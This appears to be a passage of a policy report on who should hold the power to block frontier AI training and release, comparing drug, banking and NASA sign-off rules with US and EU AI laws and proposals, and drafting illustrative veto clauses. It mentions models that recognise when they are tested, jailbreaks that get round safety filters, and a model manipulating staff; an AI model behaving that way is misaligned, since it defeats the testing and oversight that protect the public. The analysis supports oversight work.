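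Prosecutors have rarely used the criminal provision. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under it, was acquitted in 2005, although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. Ten years after the act, The Wall Street Journal described the certification rule as a big weapon sitting idle. Executives whom the authorities catch by other means do face penalties. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) tracked more than 2,000 people whom American regulators held responsible for false accounts between 1978 and 2006, and found that 93% lost their jobs and 28% faced criminal charges, though these figures exclude undetected fraud.

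### What carries over to frontier AI

The easiest rule to apply to AI is the one that keeps a batch of medicine in quarantine until someone signs for its release. A developer's systems could refuse to start a large training run, or to open a model to staff or customers, until the right person approves. Managers would then gain nothing by ignoring the reviewer or launching while a dispute continued. The protections for bank risk officers would also carry over, because requiring board approval for a dismissal makes as much sense at an AI company as at a bank. AI companies could also adopt NASA's practice of sending a written objection up the management chain with the decision.

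A person approving a frontier model has to make a different kind of judgement from a Qualified Person (QP) in medicine. By the time a QP sees a batch, a regulator has studied clinical trials and decided that the medicine's benefits outweigh its harms, so the QP only has to establish that the batch is the same medicine. A frontier model has no approved original to match, and its makers want it to do things that no earlier model could. The person who signs for it has to judge whether the product is acceptable at all, which in medicine is the regulator's job.

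Part of the decision can still work as it does in a drug factory. Someone could certify that the company tested the version it released, that staff ran every required test, and that the promised safeguards are working. An inspector could check each claim against records. It takes judgement to decide whether a model that passes could still help someone build a weapon, and a signature on that judgement mainly shows who made it. If the law punished only false statements of fact, companies would take great care when certifying the facts but could write almost anything about the remaining risk.

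Testing also reveals less about an AI model than about a batch of medicine. A few tablets from a well-mixed batch are a good guide to the rest, because a tablet's contents do not depend on the patient's intentions. A model that repeatedly refuses a dangerous request may comply when the user rephrases it, and some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. QPs also certify many batches and hear about the defects they missed. A frontier developer releases only a few models a year, so it has less evidence of whether its approval procedure works. The shuttle's 22 safe flights under a stricter procedure were too few to show whether it had worked.

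An AI safety officer who signs off would also have less support than a QP. A QP who resigns can look for work at many other manufacturers, and belongs to a profession with its own code and disciplinary body. An AI safety officer can turn to only a handful of frontier developers, has no comparable profession to appeal to, and may own shares that lose value if a release is delayed.

The consequences also differ. A manufacturer can recall a bad batch, and a company can restate its accounts. Stix and colleagues chose industries to learn from mainly by whether their harms resemble AI's in how fast and far they spread and how hard they are to reverse, and settled on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. Their choice suits decisions about publishing weights, which cannot be recalled, better than decisions about a model kept on the developer's own servers. Shuttle crews also knew the danger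 and could refuse to fly, whereas most people whom a frontier model might harm will never hear that anyone approved it.

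## What AI law now requires, and what has been proposed

The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to assess severe risks and to publish or report how they manage them, but let each company choose who decides whether to train or release a model. None requires an equivalent of the Qualified Person's certificate that a European drugmaker must have before it can legally sell a batch of medicine. In June 2026 the American government suspended a leading model without any AI statute, and several proposals since then would give public officials a more regular power to do so.

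### Published frameworks in three states

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters. These include how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company, and its "internal governance practices" for making sure staff carry out the rest. The statute refers to a decision but doesn't require the company to identify who makes it, collect more than one signature or give anyone the power to refuse.

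SB 53 allows a company's framework either to let the chief executive decide on every release after hearing from the safety team or to require the head of safety's consent. Under the first framework, the chief executive can overrule the safety team every time without breaking the law. Under the second, a company that releases a model without that consent violates its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

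SB 53 can therefore make a voluntary veto enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason not to write one down, because a vague framework is harder to breach. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company defended itself partly by calling its own wording ambiguous. A company can also remove a veto holder from its framework, as long as it publishes the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is small for companies of this size.

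SB 53 helps employees who want to object. It protects staff who work on critical safety risks from retaliation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, so directors get some information that the chief executive has not chosen, although it may reach them after the release it concerns.

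New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to regulating release decisions. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required them to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that modelled it on California's law and removed the prohibition. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will also have to register with the state and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

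Illinois has followed with SB 315. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts three states with statutes on safety frameworks. ARI considers these statutes necessary first steps, but objects that they do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. The same objection applies to the people a framework puts in charge, because a state that does not judge the safeguards is unlikely to judge whether the right person approves them.

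### The European rule on going ahead

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks (those that could affect the whole European market or large numbers of people), report serious incidents and protect the weights. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion.

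The act imposes these duties on the company as a whole. A Code of Practice gives the details, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

That chapter sets the strictest condition that any frontier developer now faces for going ahead with a model. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise, the company must first reduce the risks and, where necessary, keep the model off the market or withdraw it. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so it applies to decisions that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have no power over.

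But the rule does not specify who determines that a risk is acceptable. The company sets and applies its own criteria, and its chief executive could decide alone, but would have to justify the decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which could dispute the reasoning.

A separate commitment deals with responsibility. The company must allocate four tasks across its organisation: overseeing how it manages systemic risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The Code presumes that a company has done this properly if it follows a particular pattern:

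- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the work.
- Executives who run the business, such as the head of research, own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and has no responsibility for research or products.
- An internal or external auditor provides the assurance.

This closely resembles the way banks organise risk control. But companies can comply in other ways, and none of the four has to hold a veto. A chief risk officer who monitors a release and objects to it has met the Code's expectations, even if the objection is overruled.

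The Commission has the power to block a model, which the Code does not give to anyone inside the company. Under Article 93 of the act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. It is more likely to use this power after a problem emerges than just before a launch, because providers do not need its permission to release a model.

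### Internal use and the limits of reporting

All of these laws work best when a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in how the European rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, cover models that only a company's own staff use.

The laws' coverage of internal use is uncertain. The California and New York laws expressly cover extensive internal use, but neither defines "extensively". A company that gave a new model to 200 researchers could argue that this use was not extensive and required no review. The European act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for scientific research, though nobody has yet tested the boundaries. Its definition refers to use in the Union, so a developer that let only its staff in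 San Francisco use a model might claim that the act did not apply. Under the federal bill, regulators could act only when a company released a system.

Another gap is that neither California's nor New York's law specifies which changes to a model require a new risk summary before the next quarterly one. Companies send the state these summaries of the risks from internal use, but staff can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time without a launch. Under the European Code, a provider must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, and the provider decides which changes are material.

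Kwon and Casper's third gap is that a regulator cannot tell which internal systems exist, so it does not know what to ask about. This gap is the hardest to close by rewriting a definition. The state laws entitle officials to summaries of risk but not to the test results behind them. The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and even weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate, whereas nuclear regulators place inspectors at the plant.

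The study covers the laws as of January 2026, before New York finished amending its law and before the Hugging Face attack confirmed much of the study's argument. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that learns of an incident later than its victim, as OpenAI did, has no duty to report it before it finds out.

These gaps could also weaken a veto. If a law required someone's consent for internal deployment but didn't define the term, managers could bypass the veto holder by classifying the deployment as research. The state would have no refusal on record, just as if the veto holder had approved every deployment.

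### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

These measures outline a sign-off system. The accord adds a board committee, which nine of twelve developers almost entirely lacked when Stelling and colleagues scored them in 2025. But a committee can oversee safety just by receiving reports, and an auditor can only describe what happened. A company could set up both, keep careful controls and still let its chief executive make the final decision.

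Since then, the companies have acted mostly on their own. Anthropic has begun to embed evaluators inside the company, and Amodei notes that the accord also favoured similar steps. Anthropic has disclosed a board committee on safety and risk, although it may have planned one before the accord. By the end of November Amodei was asking for legislation. He welcomed the accord but argued that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

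### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government had already shown that it could stop a model without an agreement or a new law. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Anthropic also named Mythos 5 in its statement on the directive. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives the fullest account of these events.

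The legal basis was export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls, mostly for goods such as advanced chips. Congress did not design them to judge whether a model is safe enough for the public, so they include no test for that.

No published criterion explains why the directive applied to Fable 5. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal traced the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and the government. According to Sexton, the directive did not follow a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining its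 decision or describing any changes that had made the model safe.

Sexton suspects unequal treatment. He says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but the government responded to it very differently, and he asks whether officials were inclined to punish Anthropic after its relations with the Department of War broke down. The suspicion is reasonable, but his evidence is thin. He relies on a comparison of how well the two models write software, which doesn't show that they were equally dangerous or equally easy to jailbreak. His stronger point is that nobody can settle the matter, because the government gave no reasons that an outsider could check against the facts.

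ARI states that the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The formal review process is voluntary. Developers may submit models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small evaluation body in the Commerce Department with a budget of $15 million. CAISI can test models, but according to Sexton, the White House ultimately controls releases through executive orders and export directives.

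The directive shows that an outside refusal can work immediately, even against a company with a popular product. It also shows that a company can do little to prepare for a refusal that follows no rule, since a developer trying to avoid one would not have known which test to run, whom to satisfy or how to appeal. Sexton uses the directive to argue that the government already has a standing veto over models, in answer to people who fear that mandatory vetting would create one.

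### Bills in Congress

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), government-licensed private auditors that check developers' safety claims. If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, even during development.

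This would put a named official in charge of a defined decision, which no current American AI law does. But the official could use the power only in emergencies. As Sexton points out, neither the FRONTIER Act nor an earlier draft by the same two members requires anyone, public or private, to decide before a release whether to block the model. If nobody reported a danger, the model would be released without any official having considered whether to block it.

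After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee session on the bill in September and for new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). His proposed amendment concerns what a model can access, which mattered more in that incident than who had approved the model.

The bill's effect on state law has caused more dispute. According to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), the earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have let federal law override state AI laws for three years. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would bar state duties on risk transparency, audits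 and incident reporting, which make up much of what California and New York now require. Under a summary that Trahan published on 19 November, more protective state laws would stand. A state rule that gave someone inside the company a veto does not clearly fall into any of the three categories, so courts might have to decide whether the Act barred it.

### Vetting by the government or by auditors

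Third Way and ARI would both give outsiders power over a model, but at different points. Sexton wants a mandatory review before any frontier model reaches the public, to decide whether it is safe to release. A company could not release a model that failed. Either CAISI or the IVOs could do the review. He would make refusals temporary and reversible where possible, and let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first.

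He says a government agency has easier access to secret intelligence, but it may be slow, and a president could use it to punish a company. Private auditors might be quicker and further from politics, but the companies they examine would pay them. In either case, he wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year, more than six times its present budget.

Under ARI's blueprint, the government would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and check whether each company's framework met them and whether the company followed it. Developers would not need permission for each release. A standing team would monitor each developer, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Private verifiers could later take over some of the checking, but the government would always judge whether a framework was adequate. The blueprint covers companies that train a model with at least 10²⁶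 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. The same rules would apply to internal use and release.

ARI would also require each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its framework. Of these proposals, this comes closest to creating a Responsible Scaling Officer. But a developer would not need the officer's consent for its decisions, so it could appoint someone with no say over releases.

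Two other features would do more to stop a dangerous project. Each framework would have to state the conditions for halting development or deployment, and if people disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the company should stop until they resolved the dispute. Today management can usually go ahead during a dispute, which gives it little reason to settle one. The blueprint does not make clear whose objection would count as a dispute, so the rule could be very strong or have almost no effect.

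For threats that the standards miss, senior federal officials in named offices could order a company to halt a model's development, internal use or release, or to recall the model. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under such a rule, the government would have had to defend the Fable 5 directive before a judge within days or let the model return.

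A third approach is to regulate frontier developers as organisations instead of regulating individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, with the rules applying to companies according to measures such as their spending on AI research. This would suit internal use and continuous training, where it is hard to say when a new model exists. The paper mainly addressed whom to regulate and left the duties largely open, so it gave nobody the power to refuse a training run or release. A duty to have someone with a veto would fit this approach well, because it applies to how a company is run.

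### What the developers want

Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals in June 2026 and again on 30 November. Anthropic was the first of the two to move towards giving government the power to block dangerous AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In its own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes adding regular risk reports to what California and New York already require, and having each developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

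OpenAI's paper of the same month put more weight on evaluation. It called for a stronger CAISI as the government's leading institution for testing frontier models and for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised the paper for presenting its obligations as a list, when they have to be met in sequence and have prerequisites it doesn't state. For instance, officials can't usefully compare companies' reports until there are agreed common tests. An institution that tests models also needs legal power to act on the results before it can stop a training run or release.

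In November Amodei set out his five principles for a law. The report by Mynavi News gives the most detail on who would decide:

- Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or third parties it authorises, would test and audit models, and authorities could block those that posed an unacceptable risk, under clear procedures.
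- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- Authorities could block training or deployment if a model's safeguards fell short of the standard for its capabilities.

The second and fifth principles would give a public authority a binding veto over nearly all the decisions in a model's life cycle, including some that Anthropic's trustees have no power over. The call for "clear procedures" distinguishes this proposal from the Fable 5 directive, though Amodei has only outlined the proposal and has not yet written the procedures. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had followed the rules, so approval would not protect them from lawsuits.

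None of the five principles concerns who inside the company decides. Under his plan, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could keep making these decisions as they do now, though an official could stop them afterwards. Critics on the other side think the plan is too weak. According to Common Dreams, AI safety experts argue that it would not prevent the most dangerous advances, and Casar and Sanders would rather ban such systems.

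OpenAI's leaders answered within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which Downes (2026) quotes under the same title, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society would have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

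The second principle sounds like an approval, but it is unclear who would give it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay relies on agreement among laboratories and does not specify the first limit or who would check it. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a text-prediction score, in setting thresholds, and has promised to publish its own figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures also come from its own code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

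Downes, an education technology researcher, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards would constrain companies if someone independent judged the demonstration. Otherwise each company would judge its own, which is roughly what happens now under the Preparedness Framework.

The table compares the rules in force with the main proposals.

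| Rule or proposal | Who decides | Which decision | Does a refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Whoever the company chooses | Release; extensive internal use | Only if the company's framework makes it binding |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company; the Commission can intervene | Development, sale and use | The company may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable; the Commission can fine a company that ignores its request |
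| White House accord | The company | Not tied to a particular decision | No legal force |
| Export directive of June 2026 | The US government | Access to Fable 5 | Yes, until the government lifted it |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Emergencies, including during development | Yes |
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed auditors | Public release | Yes |
| ARI | Named federal officials, then a court | Development, internal use and release | Yes, for 72 hours unless the government seeks an extension |
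| Carnegie paper | Left open | The company's conduct as a whole | Left open |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The government | Dangerous models | Yes |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI evaluates | Testing of frontier models | Evaluation alone does not block |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Public authorities | Training, internal use and release | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Laboratories, by agreement | Passing a capability threshold | Not specified |

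The proposals would mostly move the power to refuse from the company to the government, out of worry that a company will not restrain itself. The company would still make the first decision, and an official reviewing a training run would depend on it to describe the run accurately. None of these plans requires the company to give anyone inside it the power to block a description they think is wrong.

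### The next Congress

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats to be able to pass a bill but the White House to be unenthusiastic about it.

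Trump could veto any bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act has a Republican sponsor, which gives it a better chance than a bill that only Democrats support. The incoming majority has also not agreed on how to proceed. Some future committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

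The administration's record on state laws suggests how it might respond. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Four months later the administration suspended Fable 5 without publishing any criteria, so it was evidently willing to stop a model itself despite opposing a state law that would have required only disclosure.

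Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. A state could then require a named veto holder even if Congress did not. If Congress instead passed the FRONTIER Act with its original limits on the states, a state that wanted this rule would have to persuade a court that a veto is not a form of transparency or audit.

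## How a mandate would work, and the case against it

A law that only required each frontier developer to name a veto holder would change very little. The company could appoint someone unlikely to refuse, withhold evidence from them, label a release an experiment, or fire them after their first refusal. To prevent this, the law would need rules on about ten matters besides the veto itself. The pending proposals lack these rules because they mostly give the power to refuse to officials. The clauses below are therefore illustrative, and a legislature could choose different numbers.

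### Which companies and decisions

California's law identifies large developers partly by how much computing power they use to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such thresholds quickly become outdated. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Models also perform better when they use more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would instead give companies a reason not to look for them. Dangerous abilities are also hardest to identify during training, when some of the dangers arise.

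Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This exempts start-ups, and the companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models.

A spending threshold doesn't settle which of a company's thousands of training runs need a signature, so the illustrative rule requires one for every run except those in classes of low-risk work that the veto holder has approved in advance. Managers have to argue for an exemption, and a run that nobody has classified stays blocked until it is signed.

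### The clauses

The clauses use the title "safety officer" for the veto holder.

| Matter | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Companies | Any developer, with its affiliates, that spends more than $1 billion a year on broadly capable AI |
| Decisions | Training, internal use, release, weaker safeguards and agents' access to outside networks all need the officer's signature, outside the exempt classes. Approval lapses after six months. |
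| Evidence | The file contains tests of the exact version and its safeguards, unresolved incidents, a written challenge from someone who did not build the model, and a list of events that would stop the work. The chief executive certifies that nothing important is missing. The independent directors get the same file, and the regulator gets notice that it exists. |
| Veto holder | The independent directors appoint the officer and a deputy. Neither may hold another executive post or own shares in the company. If both posts are vacant, nothing new can start. |
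| Dismissal | The officer serves four years. Only the independent directors can remove the officer, and only after the regulator has had 30 days to examine the reason. A refusal stays in force after the officer leaves. |
| Time limit | The officer has 14 days from receiving a complete file. If no answer comes, the step stays blocked and the directors decide. |
| Override | Two-thirds of the independent directors can reverse a refusal, at least seven days after it and after hearing the officer in private. A simple majority can block something the officer has approved. |
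| Reporting | Within 24 hours the company sends the regulator the refusal, the directors' reasons and each vote. It then waits ten days. When it goes ahead, it publishes the names of the directors who voted to override. |
| Emergency stop | Any trained member of staff on duty can stop a run or cut off a model, and listed events do so automatically. The officer and the head of security must both approve a restart. |
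| Records and inspection | The company keeps every request, refusal and resubmission for ten years. Inspectors can compare them with computing logs and question staff alone. |
| Penalties | The company pays up to 3% of worldwide turnover for going ahead without a signature. Individuals face penalties for knowingly false evidence or for punishing an objector, but not for an honest decision that turns out badly. |

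Some of these rules adapt those for Qualified Persons in medicine, risk officers in banks and dissenting engineers at NASA. The emergency stop is closest to one that Hastings-Woodhouse designed in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) for a hypothetical American government project to build AGI, or AI that matches people at all cognitive work. Even junior technical staff could halt a training run by calling one duty contact, who would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. The caller would have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and longer halts would need the agreement of increasingly senior people. An employee who misused this power to sabotage the project could delay it by only about an hour.

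How well the inspection rule works depends on what inspectors can see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between policies and organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews and incident records, and technical evidence such as logs and code. An inspector who saw only policies and charts could confirm that the company had an officer, but not that anyone waited for the officer's decision. Penalties also have to be large enough to influence companies. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.1% of the yearly spending at which the illustrative rule would start to apply.

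### One refused release, day by day

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a new model with filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. An outside tester finds a way around the filters, engineers repair them, and 40 more attempts all fail. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if attempts succeeded 7% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of 40 failures in a row. Ruling out a 1% success rate with the same confidence would take about 300 straight failures.

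| Day | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company files its evidence, including a staff researcher's objection that 40 attempts are too few. | The officer, the chief executive and the independent directors have the same file. The regulator knows only that it exists. |
| 12 | The officer refuses and asks for 300 attempts, which would take three weeks. The model stays closed to customers. | The chief executive, the directors and the researcher learn the reasons. The regulator does not know of the refusal. |
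| 13 | The chief executive asks for an override because a rival is about to launch. | The directors and the officer learn of the request. |
| 19 | The directors hear the officer alone, then the chief executive and an expert they have hired. Five of the seven vote to let 200 vetted customers use the model, if the extra tests start at once. | The officer and the chief executive learn the result and the reasons. |
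| 20 | The company reports the override. | The regulator now has the refusal, the reasons and all seven votes, and can question the officer. |
| 30 | The wait ends, the regulator has not acted, and the 200 customers get access. | The public learns that the officer refused and which five directors disagreed. Details of the filters stay confidential. |
| 40 | Four of the 300 attempts succeed. The officer cuts off access. | The directors, the chief executive and the customers learn within the hour, and the regulator the next day. |

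The officer can act on day 40 because the override settled only the original request, and the test results are new evidence. The directors would have to vote again to restore access.

If engineers had started the extra tests on the day of the refusal, they would have finished on day 33. The override got the model to a few customers only three days earlier. Because of the ten-day wait, a company would gain little by overriding a refusal to save time, so most overrides would reflect disagreement about how much evidence is enough. The regulator has no veto in this example, but the ten days would give it time to use one if another law provided it.

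The day-40 result is invented, and it makes the officer's decision look good. If all 300 attempts had failed, the refusal would have delayed an apparently safe model by 18 days. Nobody could have known on day 12 which result to expect.

### A signature that changes nothing

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations often adopt a procedure because outsiders expect it, while the real work goes on as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite them in warning that a company may have a committee with no influence or a binding policy that staff routinely bypass. Managers at a frontier developer could fix a launch date, sell the product in advance and only then ask the responsible officer to approve the release. By then a refusal would cost so much that the officer would hesitate to refuse.

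Research on other kinds of workplace rule suggests that they work better when particular people are responsible for the results. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, examines the workforces of 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and their employers' efforts to bring more women and black employees into management. Assigning this responsibility had the broadest effect and made the other measures work better. Training managers and evaluating them on diversity had the least effect. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a company can count promotions but not the disasters that an officer prevented.

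The illustrative clauses require a signature when training starts and again before internal use, so the officer is involved before a launch date exists. With the software lock, staff cannot bypass the officer without leaving a trace in the logs. These rules would catch a company that skipped the procedure, but they would do much less about an officer who signs everything. To detect that, an inspector would have to check how often requests changed after being challenged.

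### An agreeable officer, or a scapegoat

Directors can avoid trouble by appointing an officer who rarely objects. Protection from dismissal may even encourage this, because directors who cannot easily remove an officer will take more care to choose a compliant one. The regulator could check candidates' qualifications and independence, but it should not have a say over their opinions. The best remedy is probably to compare officers' records across companies. If one company's officer changed no requests in three years while officers at other companies changed a fifth of theirs, the directors who appointed that officer would have to explain why.

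Protection from dismissal is also hard to enforce, because an employer can usually find another reason. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that the researchers had broken company policies on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The illustrative clauses would have the regulator examine the reason before an officer's dismissal took effect, but they would not protect the officer's staff in the same way, so a company could keep the officer and remove the people who find the evidence.

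The officer could also become a scapegoat. After a disaster, a chief executive could blame the officer who signed the approval. Managers might also take less care because they saw risk as the officer's job, as managers at American banks apparently did after their banks appointed chief risk officers. The chief executive's certificate is meant to prevent this by making anyone who withheld a bad test result answerable for it. Publishing the names of directors who override a refusal spreads responsibility further. Still, an officer who approved a model that later caused harm would face public criticism even if the decision was reasonable, and some good candidates will turn down the job for that reason.

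### Doubtful evidence and blocked models

An officer may suspect that a model is dangerous but be unable to prove it. Testers cannot always establish what a model can do during training, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. The officer would therefore have to refuse almost everything if companies had to prove that such models were safe, and approve almost everything if the officer had to prove that they were dangerous.

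An officer who hasn't proved danger can still defend a refusal by naming the evidence that would reverse it, as the officer in the example did by asking for 300 attempts. This works when a test could settle the disagreement. Otherwise, the disagreement is about how much risk the public should bear. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on a 1983 report by the US National Research Council that distinguished estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. A company employee may be well placed to estimate a risk but has no special authority to accept it on everyone else's behalf. A mandate would work better if a public body set the acceptable level of risk, as regulators do for medicines.

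A mandate would sometimes keep useful models from being released. A delayed model might have helped researchers find drugs or helped companies fix software flaws before attackers found them. If the officer wrongly refused one safe release in ten, and each refusal lasted 18 days, the average release would come 1.8 days later, plus any part of the 14-day review that the company could not run alongside its other preparations. That delay is tolerable if overrides work. It would be much longer if directors always backed the officer, which they might, because people blame them for a disaster more readily than for a cure that came late. To counter this, auditors could review refusals as well as approvals, and the company could open a model to a few users while the dispute continued.

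### Rivals without the same rule

A company that restricts itself when its competitors don't may fall behind them, which was part of Anthropic's case for dropping its promise to pause. This is a sound objection to a voluntary veto with no exceptions, and a good reason to put all the competitors under the same law. If every covered company needs an officer's approval, all of them bear the burden of a careful officer, and none can gain an advantage by abolishing the post.

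A common rule would still affect companies differently because some officers would be stricter than others. A company whose officer refused at three stages of one model could lose 54 days, longer than the six-week delay that Amodei called very substantial. Shared standards for the evidence would reduce these differences. Compliance also has fixed costs, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the largest developers absorb them most easily.

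Foreign developers are the harder problem, because an American law could not make them wait for approval. Directors could cite foreign competition in every override, and sometimes they would be right. The law could require directors to state when a foreign rival's plans had influenced their decision, so that the regulator could see how often the argument decided the outcome and whether the rival released the model they had feared.

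### Boards that do not fit

The illustrative clauses rely on independent directors who can defy the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who defied him. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company whose directors also oversee search and advertising. Gomez and colleagues similarly expect companies to adapt internal audit to their own models and security needs.

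A law could treat the clauses as the default and let a company propose another arrangement if it showed the regulator that someone independent would still hold the veto. The EU's Code of Practice takes a similar approach to overseeing risk, though without requiring a veto. This flexibility could make the rule too vague. Meta might have to place its veto with someone outside the company, because the person being checked could remove any director.

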